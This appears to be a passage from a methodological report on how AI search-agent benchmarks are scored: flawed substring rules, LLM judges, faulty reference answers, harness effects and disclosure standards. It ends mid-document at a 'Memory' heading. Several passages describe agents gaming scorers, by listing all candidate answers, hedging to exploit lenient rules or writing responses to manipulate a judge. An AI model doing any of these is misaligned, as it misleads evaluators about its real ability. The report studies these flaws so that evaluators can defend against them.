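Benchmark developers can test a scorer before any agent takes the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues produced a checklist for doing this and applied it to ten agent benchmarks. Under the checklist, substring matching should handle negation, give no credit to an agent that lists every possible answer, and use reference answers complex enough to prevent guessing. Developers who use an LLM judge should provide evidence that it is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and should protect it against responses written to manipulate it.

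The table gives the verdicts for three of the benchmarks. τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer.

| Check | τ-bench | WebArena | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles negation | Fails | Fails | Not scored |
| Resists listing all answers | Fails | Fails | Not scored |
| Prevents guessing | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Has evidence that its LLM judge is accurate | No judge | Unclear | No judge |
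| Resists manipulation of its LLM judge | No judge | Fails | No judge |

GAIA has no verdict on negation or listing because it doesn't use substring matching. Its rule compares the whole answer, so a negated answer or a list of guesses would normally fail. WebArena's entry is "unclear" because the paper contradicts itself. The main text criticizes the benchmark for using an LLM judge without validating it, but the detailed assessment marks it as passing and cites an accuracy test in WebArena's own paper.

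The negation verdicts come from reading how the benchmarks work, so they don't measure how often a negated answer passed. Zhu and colleagues did test listing, on τ-bench, with an agent that simply output all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

The 40% figure exaggerates the effect of outputting all the data, because most of it comes from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Some requests were impossible, and the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Outputting all the data added only about 2 points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks.

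WebArena's LLM judge similarly accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that flaws in WebArena's scoring raised reported performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

GAIA is the only multi-hop research benchmark among these, and the researchers selected benchmarks that companies had used up to March 2025, the month before BrowseComp came out. But developers could easily run the same trivial agents on a search benchmark. An agent that returns nothing and one that answers every question with a long list of plausible names should both score close to zero.

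### Planting wrong answers

Trivial agents can reveal large flaws in a scorer, and planted answers can test it for specific mistakes. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, used planted answers to check a rule-based scorer for BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that agents solve by analyzing data. The scorer looked for things such as accepted names, sets of identifiers and numbers within a range. The 32 planted wrong answers included negated statements ("not" followed by the right label), hedged guesses (the right label "or" another), extra identifiers, and numbers outside the permitted range.

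The standard rules rejected only 16 of the 32 wrong answers. They did worst when they only checked whether the answer contained a name or term. The rules for accepted names rejected one of six wrong answers, and the rules that checked for any or all of several terms rejected none of four. Rules that checked the order or grouping of items rejected every wrong answer.

Kassis then made the scorer reject any answer that contained a negation word, offered alternatives, or was longer than 15 words. With these restrictions, it rejected 31 of the 32 wrong answers and still accepted 16 of the 17 right ones. The right answer it missed had also failed under the standard rules, because the program read only the first number in it.

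Applying the stricter rules to the agents' real answers from 420 runs changed no scores. The standard rules had serious flaws, but the agents had not given the kinds of wrong answers that those rules would accept. The 50% false acceptance rate on planted answers therefore measures how the program handles difficult cases, and would be a very poor estimate of its error rate in use.

It would also be unsafe to conclude that the holes in the scoring program don't matter. These agents had instructions to end with a single answer line, and Kassis did not train them on the program's marks. An agent trained with a scorer's verdicts as its reward has many chances to learn that hedging raises its score.

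Separate tests of the scoring code on 313 prepared examples found two bugs that were not obvious from the overall results. One made the program accept "LINE-2" when the right answer was "LINE", and the other made it reject a valid way of writing sample names. Only the second had affected any scores.

The restriction on negation shows the main danger of fixing a scorer with planted wrong answers alone. It would reject "It opened on 4 May 1894, not in 1892", which is a good answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) guards against this by pairing each planted fault with a similar correct answer. In that study the fault is an out-of-date clause, and the judge gets credit only if it rejects the answer for the right reason. The main measure is

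discrimination = share of faults caught − share of matched correct answers flagged.

A judge that rejects everything catches every fault but has a discrimination of zero, as does a judge that accepts everything.

The same design would work for a search benchmark. For the Kelsby library, with "4 May 1894" as the reference answer, the pairs might be:

| Possible mistake | Planted wrong answer | Matching right answer |
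|---|---|---|
| Near miss | "14 May 1894" | "May 4th, 1894" |
| List of candidates | "Either 4 May 1894 or 9 June 1892" | "Friday, 4 May 1894" |
| Negation | "It did not open on 4 May 1894" | "It opened on 4 May 1894, not in 1892" |
| Answer buried in a wrong conclusion | "A newspaper gives 4 May 1894, but it opened in 1892" | "A local history gives 1892, but it opened on 4 May 1894" |
| Reliance on memory | "1892", if popular websites give that year | "4 May 1894" |

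A useful test needs many such pairs from different questions. If a scorer rejects all *n* planted wrong answers of one kind, the upper 95% limit on its false acceptance rate for that kind is roughly 3/*n*, or about 5% for 60 answers and 1% for 300. Each kind of mistake needs its own test, because a limit calculated from near misses does not apply to lists.

Developers would also need to read some of the real answers that the scorer accepted, to see which mistakes agents make. Reading alone is a slow way to find false acceptances from a strong agent. If an agent gets 90% of its answers right and the scorer accepts 5% of the wrong ones, only about one accepted answer in 180 is wrong.

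## What happens when the reference answer is wrong or not the only one?

A scorer can compare an agent's answer with the reference answer perfectly and still give the wrong mark if the reference is faulty. The agent may then lose a mark for being right, or gain one by repeating the question writer's mistake. Three published audits have found such faults in BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus.

### Four kinds of fault

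The simplest fault is a spelling mistake. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found two BrowseComp reference answers that misspell a person's name. If the Harrow Point reference answer were "Edwin Sorely", exact match would reject the correct spelling, "Sorley". An LLM judge would usually accept it, so this fault probably lowers BrowseComp scores only slightly.

A more serious error occurs when a question writer merges two people with the same name. While collecting evidence for BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and colleagues found a question about a book whose author later returned to acting. The book's author and the actor were different people, so nobody met all the conditions. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar question, which credited the author of an article with a medal that a namesake had won. An agent that makes the same mistake as the question writer is marked correct,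 while a more careful agent may notice the conflict, rule out the expected answer and keep searching.

Some questions have several answers that fit the clues, so an agent that finds a correct answer can still be marked wrong. One of the questions that Chen, Ma and colleagues removed asks for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum. The forum credits three usernames, but the reference answer includes only one. Another question asks for a player's previous team, though the player had belonged to several.

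Facts can also change after someone writes the question, so several BrowseComp questions fix a date with a phrase such as "as of 2023". This works only if agents can still find out what was true at the time. Zhao and colleagues describe a question in DeepSearchQA, another web search test, that needs figures for 2023, but the relevant page opens on those for 2022. A reader has to click to change the year, and the web address stays the same, so a tool that reads only the static page can't get the 2023 figures. None of the faulty questions that the three audits describe clearly results from a changed fact, so there is little evidence of how common this fault is.

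### What the BrowseComp-Plus annotators found

Chen, Ma and colleagues removed 13 of the 1,005 questions their annotators checked (about 1.3%) because the answer was ambiguous or not unique. They also found questions that were "inherently flawed", like the one about the actor, but don't say how many.

The annotators worked from the reference answer, so they had little reason to look for other answers that fit the question. The BrowseComp-ZH check did include a search for other answers, and it removed more than a quarter of the questions.

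### How FINEVERIFY found ten more

FINEVERIFY is mainly a method for choosing among several answers to the same question. A model splits the question into requirements, about 13 for an average BrowseComp-Plus question, and looks for evidence that a proposed answer meets each one. It labels each requirement "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". The method then picks the answer with the largest share of supported requirements.

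Zhao and colleagues used these records to audit a random sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They suspected a false clue if an agent gave the reference answer but at least one requirement lacked support, and several right answers if two or more different answers had full support. Two of the researchers independently examined each suspicious case, using web search if needed, and counted it as an error only if both agreed.

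They confirmed ten errors, which fall into three groups:

| Fault | Questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The question contains a false clue | 4 | Reword the question and keep the reference answer |
| Different people, books or teams fit the clues | 3 | Accept the other answers too |
| One person or place has several names | 3 | Accept the other names too |

Only six of the ten repairs change which answers the scorer should accept, but the false clues can still lower an agent's score. A clue in one question dated a hospital to after 1930 when it was older, so an agent that checked the clue correctly would have had reason to reject the reference answer.

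### Why ten errors in 200 is a minimum

Ten errors in 200 questions is 5%, but the sample may contain more, because the check for false clues works only if an agent gives the reference answer. On a single attempt, the two models in the study answered 49.5% and 60.5% of the sample correctly. Repeated attempts allow more questions to be checked, but the check can't flag a question if no attempt gives the reference answer.

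The check for several answers works only if an agent finds at least two of them and the fixed corpus contains evidence for both. BrowseComp-Plus collected its supporting pages to fit the reference answers, so evidence for another answer may be missing. Both checks could miss a wrong reference answer, because agents might never give it and only one other answer might have full support.

Audits in other fields also suggest that automatic checks miss many faults. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of scanned documents used to test classification. An automatic method estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong, while human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), automatic signals caught two to four of nine flaws that experts had found in a set of multiple-choice questions. These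 methods differ from FINEVERIFY, so the figures don't show how many errors it missed.

The 5% also comes from a sample of only the 830 BrowseComp questions in BrowseComp-Plus, so it doesn't estimate the error rate for the whole test. Even if the checks had caught every fault in the sample, chance alone would leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9% for those 830 questions. The error rate could be higher among the other 436 BrowseComp questions, because many of them were dropped when nobody could complete the evidence, and a wrong reference answer is one possible reason for that.

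Counting confirmed cases gives a firmer figure for BrowseComp. Chen, Ma and colleagues removed 13 faulty or ambiguous questions, and Zhao and colleagues found ten more among those that remained. That makes at least 23 out of 1,266, or 1.8%.

### What the Bathys developers accepted

Chen, Yuan and colleagues list eight BrowseComp questions on which they accepted an answer that differed from the reference. Two involve the misspelled names. In another five, the accepted answer differs in punctuation, adds a few words, or uses another name for the same thing.

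The eighth question asks for a person, and the researchers accepted both a fuller version of the expected name and a different person's name. One clue mentions a school without saying what kind. If a professional training school counts, the second person meets all five conditions. A judge that followed the standard BrowseComp prompt would reject the second name.

These eight questions affect the scores by 0.6 points at most. Without them, the larger Bathys model would drop from 80.5% to about 79.9% and keep its place in the paper's results table. An ordinary LLM judge would probably accept most of the eight answers anyway.

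The comparison with other models is a bigger concern. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found these cases while marking their own agents' answers. Of the 17 other models with a BrowseComp score in their table, they tested only two themselves and copied the other 15 scores from published reports. Some of those models may have lost marks on the same eight questions, and others may have had an equally tolerant judge, but the table doesn't show which. Combining new measurements with published scores is common, and Pang and colleagues do it too.

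### Why one-sided repairs favor the repairer

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers. Agents A and B each answer 80% of the questions correctly. On the 50 faulty questions, each gives the right answer 40 times, the wrong reference answer 5 times, and another wrong answer 5 times. With an otherwise perfect scorer, each agent earns 760 marks on the sound questions and 5 undeserved marks on the faulty ones, for a score of 76.5%.

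A's developers now read its rejected answers, find the 40 that were right, and correct the reference answers to those questions. The table shows the effect of different repairs.

| Repair | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Correct the 40 faults and re-mark only A | 80.5% | 76.5% |
| Correct the same 40 faults and re-mark both | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Correct all 50 faults and re-mark both | 80.0% | 80.0% |

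Re-marking only A gives it a four-point lead over an equally good agent, although every correction is justified. Re-marking B as well removes most of that lead. Some remains because the developers found the 40 faults through questions that A had answered correctly, and B would typically get only 32 of those right if its successes on them are unrelated to A's. A also keeps its five undeserved marks because nobody has checked the answers that the scorer accepted.

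Medical researchers call a similar practice "discrepancy analysis". They compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect standard one and run a further test only on the patients for whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, advises against this because it gives biased estimates. Researchers can still keep the useful information, as in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, by investigating the disagreements and reporting the findings without using them to recalculate the test's performance.

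### The case for disclosure, and a fairer repair

Chen, Yuan and colleagues have a reasonable defense. They list every case with the reference answer, the accepted answer and a reason, so a reader who disagrees can subtract the marks. They also separate spelling and naming differences from the question with a second valid answer. Their judging rules come from the published code of another search agent, Agents-A1, and allow differences in punctuation, equivalent names and minor typing errors. Any developer who used those rules could accept the same variants without a correction. The rules don't cover the eighth question, where the accepted answer is a different person, but that case is worth only 0.08 points.

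Open lists can also expose answers to search agents. This paper and *FINEVERIFY* both print real BrowseComp questions with their answers in plain text. Researchers could instead publish the question numbers and reasons openly and encrypt the answers.

Correcting a benchmark fairly means re-marking every system's saved answers, as *MagTrace* did after correcting its scorer, and checking accepted answers for faults as well as rejected ones. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, came close. Experts reviewed the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, along with 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. *BioEVAL* then excluded the questions that failed the review or needed revision, and recalculated every model's score from its original responses.

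Reviewers also need evidence before they change a reference answer, because agents that disagree with it are often wrong. For *Physics* (2025), a set of university physics problems, reviewers checked 157 problems where two models gave the same answer but the reference answer was different. They confirmed only six errors in the reference answers.

Developers can also test whether a repair has favored their own system. Zhao and colleagues ran every method in their main comparison on the repaired sample, then repeated the test with GPT-5-mini on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions they had not repaired. FINEVERIFY scored 11.0 points higher than a single attempt on the repaired sample and 10.7 points higher on the unrepaired one, so the repairs don't explain its gain. It led the next-best method by only two questions on the repaired sample and one on the other, so that lead is much less secure.

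### The ceiling on scores

Let *k* be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, *p* the share of the sound questions that an agent gets right, and *m* the share of the faulty questions on which it gives the wrong reference answer. If the scorer makes no mistakes of its own,

score = (1 − *k*)*p* + *km*.

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, an agent that always answers correctly scores 95%. Its expected score is slightly higher if some of those questions instead have several correct answers and the reference lists only one, because the agent will sometimes give the listed one.

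The next table is based on three assumptions: 5% of reference answers are wrong, agents answer those questions as accurately as the rest, and their answers never match a wrong reference answer.

| Answers that are right | Score | Share of rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The problem, like false rejections by a strict scorer, grows as agents improve. *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether a model can tell when someone on the phone has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct. Its best model scores 86.1%, so the paper concludes that label quality is not what limits the model. The best BrowseComp agents, at over 90%, may be much closer to the highest score their benchmark's reference answers allow.

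When scores are near the maximum, wrong reference answers can also put a less accurate agent ahead of a more accurate one. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong. An agent that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Another agent that gets all the sound questions right but gives the wrong reference answer on 40% of the faulty ones scores 97%.

An agent might repeat a question writer's mistake because it relied on the same misleading page, or because the answer had leaked. Models that answer questions can also share mistakes with each other, as LLM judges do. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Shared mistakes matter more as developers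 use language models to write and check questions.

Evidence from image recognition suggests that faulty labels can reverse a ranking of models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on ImageNet images whose labels human raters had corrected. Models that did better on these images under the original labels tended to do worse under the corrected ones. This pattern disappeared when models got credit for a correct answer anywhere in their top five guesses, though the rankings still changed. The effect may be weaker for search agents, since many of the image models had probably learned from training labels with similar faults.

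Nobody has published the figures needed to test for this on BrowseComp. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions. If 5% of the reference answers, or 63, were wrong, Astra could gain that lead by matching the wrong answer on 14 more of those questions than Sol. There is no sign that this happened, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes HLE-Verified, a version of Humanity's Last Exam that labels each question as verified, revised or uncertain. If BrowseComp had the same labels, developers could more easily check whether a narrow lead holds on the verified questions alone, and report that score.

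## How far can scoring choices move a score or a ranking?

When a scorer is reasonably accurate, its errors usually change a search agent's score by a few percentage points. That is enough to reorder the leading models, which are often less than a point apart. Changing the search tool or another part of the harness can change a model's score by ten points or more.

### From the true rate to the score

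Let *p* again be the share of answers that are right, *r* the scorer's false rejection rate and *a* its false acceptance rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the score, *s*, gives a straight line:

*s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *r* − *a*).

If a grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *r* of correct ones, an agent that gets everything wrong scores *a*, an agent that gets everything right scores 1 − *r*, and each percentage point of true accuracy adds 1 − *r* − *a* points to the score.

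Suppose a scorer rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones. An agent that gets 80% right scores 76.6%, and an agent that gets 20% right scores 21.4%. The true gap of 60 points shrinks to 55.2.

The score is too high when *p* is below *a*/(*r* + *a*), which is 37.5% in this example, and too low when *p* is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more lenient judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its scores are too high for every agent that gets less than 75% right, which could be all the agents on a hard benchmark.

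### Correcting a score

Anyone who knows both error rates can work backward from the score to the true rate:

*p* = (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*).

For the agent that scored 76.6%, this gives 0.736/0.92, or 80%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula works only if *r* + *a* is less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the scorer accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the score contains no information about *p* and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules out this case. The score should also lie between *a* and 1 − *r*. With the error rates above, a score of 96% would give a true rate of 101%, suggesting that the error rates are wrong for that agent or that chance has affected the score.

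In practice, researchers have to estimate *r* and *a* by having people mark a sample of answers, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues show how to include this. If there are *n* test questions, and the sample contains *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*R* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*W*] ÷ (1 − *r* − *a*)².

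The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For a score of 76.6% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, with a sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected rate is 80%, plus or minus 4.6 points. The correction removes an error of 3.4 points but doubles the margin, which is 2.3 points for the uncorrected score.

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from *r*, because most of this agent's answers are right. Lee and colleagues recommend marking a small pilot sample to decide how many answers of each kind to collect. Here, a sample of about 167 right and 33 wrong answers would reduce the margin to 4.0 points with no extra marking.

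### When the ranking changes

If a scorer has the same error rates for every agent, and *r* + *a* is less than 1, its mistakes cannot change the expected ranking, because every agent's expected score rises with its true score along the same straight line. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that on DRACO, a test of longer research reports, the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points but leaves the systems in the same order.

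The ranking can change when the scorer's error rate differs between agents. Suppose agent A gets 80% of its answers right and agent B gets 76%. The scorer accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects 10% of A's right answers and only 2% of B's. A then scores 72% and B scores about 74.5%, so the weaker agent leads.

In this example, A loses its lead once the scorer rejects more than 6.9% of A's correct answers. Near the top of a leaderboard, a much lower rejection rate is enough to change the order. If A gets 92% of questions right and B gets 91%, and the scorer makes no mistakes on B's answers, rejecting 1.1% of A's correct answers puts B ahead.

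Error rates often differ because agents write their answers differently, as in the earlier case of the citation marker. They can also differ between settings of the same model. In earlier DRACO tests, Anthropic had models put the finished report between tags and graded only the text inside them. At high reasoning effort, the models occasionally left out the tags, so complete reports were scored as empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file, which recovered the lost points in control runs.

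*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a ranking reversal in real data. The paper compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The table shows how far ahead or behind Gemma appeared with each of two LLM judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
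|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | 12.7 points behind | 11.5 points behind |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | 33.0 behind | 21.8 behind |
| Correction with separate error rates | 0.2 behind | 6.6 behind |

The shared correction made the comparison worse because the judges were much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, 1 − *r* − *a* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates avoided a confident wrong result, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more. Another method, PPI++, starts with the accuracy people measured on a sample of each model's answers, then adjusts it using the judge's scores on the rest. It put the right model ahead, but by 13 to 15 points.

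A judge that compares a short answer with a reference answer should do much better than this. For the judge of legal questions described earlier, 1 − *r* − *a* was about 0.82. Fiedler's math results are more relevant to a close leaderboard because the two models were only 0.3 points apart. The judges were also better, with values of 1 − *r* − *a* between 0.40 and 0.67, but their uncorrected scores still put the slightly better model 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ.

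### Sampling error

Even a perfect scorer leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its builders could have asked. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

| Test | Questions | Example score | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 84% | 2.0 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 70% | 3.1 points |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | 78% | 4.8 points |
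| A BrowseComp subset | 200 | 66% | 6.6 points |
| Seal-0 | 111 | 66% | 8.8 points |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 75% | 8.5 points |

On the smaller tests, sampling error can easily exceed the effect of a decent scorer's mistakes. Chen, Yuan and colleagues say their Bathys agents' strongest relative result is on Seal-0, where the larger agent leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.5 points, or five questions.

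These margins are for single scores. When two agents answer the same questions, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, so the difference between them is usually less uncertain than the separate margins imply. The best test uses only the questions that only one agent got right.

One stage of training raised the larger Bathys model from 65.0% to 66.5% on a 200-question subset of BrowseComp, a net gain of three answers. Chen, Yuan and colleagues say this does not establish statistical significance. Even if the two versions had differed on only three questions, all three would favor the same version a quarter of the time by chance alone. The versions probably differed on many more, which would make a net gain of three even less surprising. Readers can check how many only if researchers publish the marks for each question.

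### The search tool

On BrowseComp-Plus, switching from the word-matching method BM25 to neural search raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, about seven times the margin for a typical BrowseComp score.

The search tool also changed the ranking. These five models from the same experiment by Chen, Ma and colleagues are in order of their BM25 scores:

| Model | With BM25 | With neural search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
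| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.7% | 22.4 points |

A ranking made with one search engine may not hold with another. When the search engine changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from first to last and Claude Sonnet 4 from last to first. Gemini 2.5 Pro also searched less than the other four models, about six times per question with the neural tool, which may be why it gained the least. These models are old, but the rankings of newer ones could change in the same way.

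Smaller changes to the tools also affect scores. In the main experiment, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, a few hundred words. Adding a tool that opens whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B, which used the tool about once every four questions, gained only 1.3 points.

The model's reasoning effort had a larger effect. With neural search, the open model gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at low effort and 34.6% at high effort, while the larger gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9% and 42.9%. The larger model scored higher when both used the same setting, but the smaller model at high effort scored almost ten points higher than the larger one at low effort.

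### The rest of the harness

Instructions for using a tool can raise a score more than the tool itself. *SearchSwarm* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 BrowseComp questions. The model scored 47.7% in an existing research harness and 50.0% when it could also hand parts of the work to helper agents. With added instructions on how to delegate, brief the helpers and report with citations, it scored 57.7%.

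In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each question and the official scorer. One harness was a simple loop of reasoning and tool use. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst.

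The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault. Counting those attempts as wrong cuts the gap to 14 points, so the rule for failed runs changed the result by as much as many harnesses do. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for some of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

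Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are similar in ability. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. They compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the models' order reversed in six of the nine comparisons.

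The large effect of the harness is convincing, but the reversals are weaker evidence. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one successful attempt out of 200. Zhang and colleagues also chose models close together on a coding leaderboard, so the differences between models were bound to be small. They acknowledge that the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that researchers should compare the effect of a new harness with the effect of rerunning the old one. In its own tests, which gave agents no web access, no harness led consistently, and one that helped one model could hurt another. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a low score can result from a poor connection.

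*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on general office and computer tasks. The best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine models, but 39.2 points apart for a Qwen model.

*CORE* shows how to compare search-agent harnesses fairly. It runs the same model in three harnesses with the same settings, questions, documents, search index, judge and context limit. It also reports how many searches each harness makes and how much text the model produces, which helps readers see whether a higher score came from doing more work.

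### Retries

Chen, Yuan and colleagues used the self-checks and retries described earlier for their main Bathys results, but not when they compared training methods. On BrowseComp, the larger model scored 80.5% on all 1,266 questions with the self-checks and retries, and 75.5% on only 200 questions without them. The researchers warn against comparing the two scores.

The other three benchmarks give a better estimate, because the scores with and without the checks cover the same questions.

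| Benchmark | Without checks and retries | With checks and retries | Extra answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 72.0% | 78.2% | 18 of 289 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 75.0% | 5 of 100 |
| Seal-0 | 62.2% | 65.8% | 4 of 111 |

Across the three, the score rose 5.4 points, from 69.4% to 74.8%. These were separate runs, so chance may account for some of the gain.

Retries can also hide a drop in performance. Without them, the last stage of training lowered the BrowseComp-ZH score from 75.8% to 72.0%. A reader who compared 75.8% with the main result of 78.2%, which includes retries, would wrongly conclude that this stage had helped. Chen, Yuan and colleagues report the drop and caution against crediting the final score to training alone.

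Retries are a legitimate part of a product if users get them too. They are a problem only when a table compares an agent that had several attempts with one that had a single attempt, and presents the gap in scores as a difference between models.

### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic's system cards describe the BrowseComp set-up in some detail, but two cards from consecutive months do not give the same information. The table covers the single-agent tests in the two cards' BrowseComp sections.

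| Setting | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web search, page reading, code execution and tool calls from code | The same |
| Token budget per question | 10 million for the main score | 1 million to 10 million |
| Compression of long histories | Starts at 200,000 tokens | Starts at 200,000 tokens |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | An unreleased setting when varying the budget; low to maximum in another test |
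| Blocked sites | List in the appendix | List in the appendix |
| Judge | Not named | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Attempts per question | Not stated | Not stated |

The token budget matters because an agent with more tokens can search for longer. Testing several budgets, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, is better than reporting results for only the largest. But customers cannot reproduce that test exactly because it used an unreleased effort setting. Anthropic ran the comparison models at maximum effort, so the effort settings differed within the same chart.

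The undisclosed judge matters less if Anthropic used similar judges for both models, but a reader can't tell whether it did. The number of attempts matters more, because a table could label a single run, an average of five runs or the best answer from five attempts as "BrowseComp accuracy", and these are very different measurements.

A limit on output can also lower a score even when a model gives no wrong answers. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, roughly 9% to 15% of the attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and its predecessor reached the output limit before giving a final answer. Anthropic disclosed that it counted these attempts as incorrect and described the scores as conservative. It also warned that OfficeQA scores depend heavily on the harness and are much lower when models have to read the original PDF files.

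*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a good model for reporting the basic details. For each test in the firm's main index, a table lists the number of questions and repeats, the response type, the scoring method and whether the model can use tools. The firm also publishes some of its judge prompts and a history of changes to its methods. A laboratory could add a similar row for each benchmark with very little work.

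Several researchers have proposed longer lists of what to report. Zhang and colleagues want a "Harness Card" that covers tools, context, limits, retries and the agent's checks on its own work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends reporting the model version, harness, tool permissions, retry and time limits, computing environment and token use. Fiedler's checklist covers the judge's error rates and how researchers measured them. A search benchmark needs information about both the harness and the scorer, because the harness produces the answer that the scorer marks.

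### The minimum for comparing two scores

Two scores are comparable only if both reports state at least the following:

- **Model:** the exact version and reasoning effort.
- **Questions:** the benchmark version, the number of questions, and any that the testers removed or whose reference answers they changed.
- **Search:** the search engine or fixed corpus, the other tools, the blocked sites and, for the live web, the dates of the test.
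- **Limits:** the maximum number of tokens and steps, and how the harness shortens a long history.
- **Attempts:** the number of agents and attempts per question, and how the harness chose the answer that went to the scorer.
- **Scorer:** the rule for extracting the answer, the rule or full prompt for comparing it, the judge model, and any measured error rates for that agent.
- **Failed runs:** whether crashes, timeouts and missing answers count as wrong.
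- **Result:** the number of accepted answers, the total number of questions, the number of repeated runs and the margin of error.

If two runs differ only in the model, the difference in their scores measures the difference between the models, within the margin of error. If the harness also differs, the comparison is between two complete systems. It can still help someone choose between products, but it does not show which model is better.

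Reports should also include the agent's answer and mark for each question, encrypted if publishing them openly would spoil the test. Other researchers could then re-mark the answers with a different scorer. The original report needs to state the token limit and number of retries, because researchers could not work these out from the answers.

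## Can an agent be marked right without having done the research?

An agent can be marked right without having done the research, because the scorer usually receives only its response. Even a perfect scorer accepts a right answer that the agent remembered, guessed, copied from a page that had leaked the test, or reached by mistake. Suppose Thomas Arkle, the building contractor in the Harrow Point example, was also born in Kelsby. An agent that mistook him for the designer would still look up the Kelsby library and reply "4 May 1894".

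How often an agent can be marked right without having done the research depends on the benchmark. A good model can answer more than half of a sample of HotpotQA questions without any true documents to read. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents that don't retrieve a page with the answer are almost never right.

### Memory

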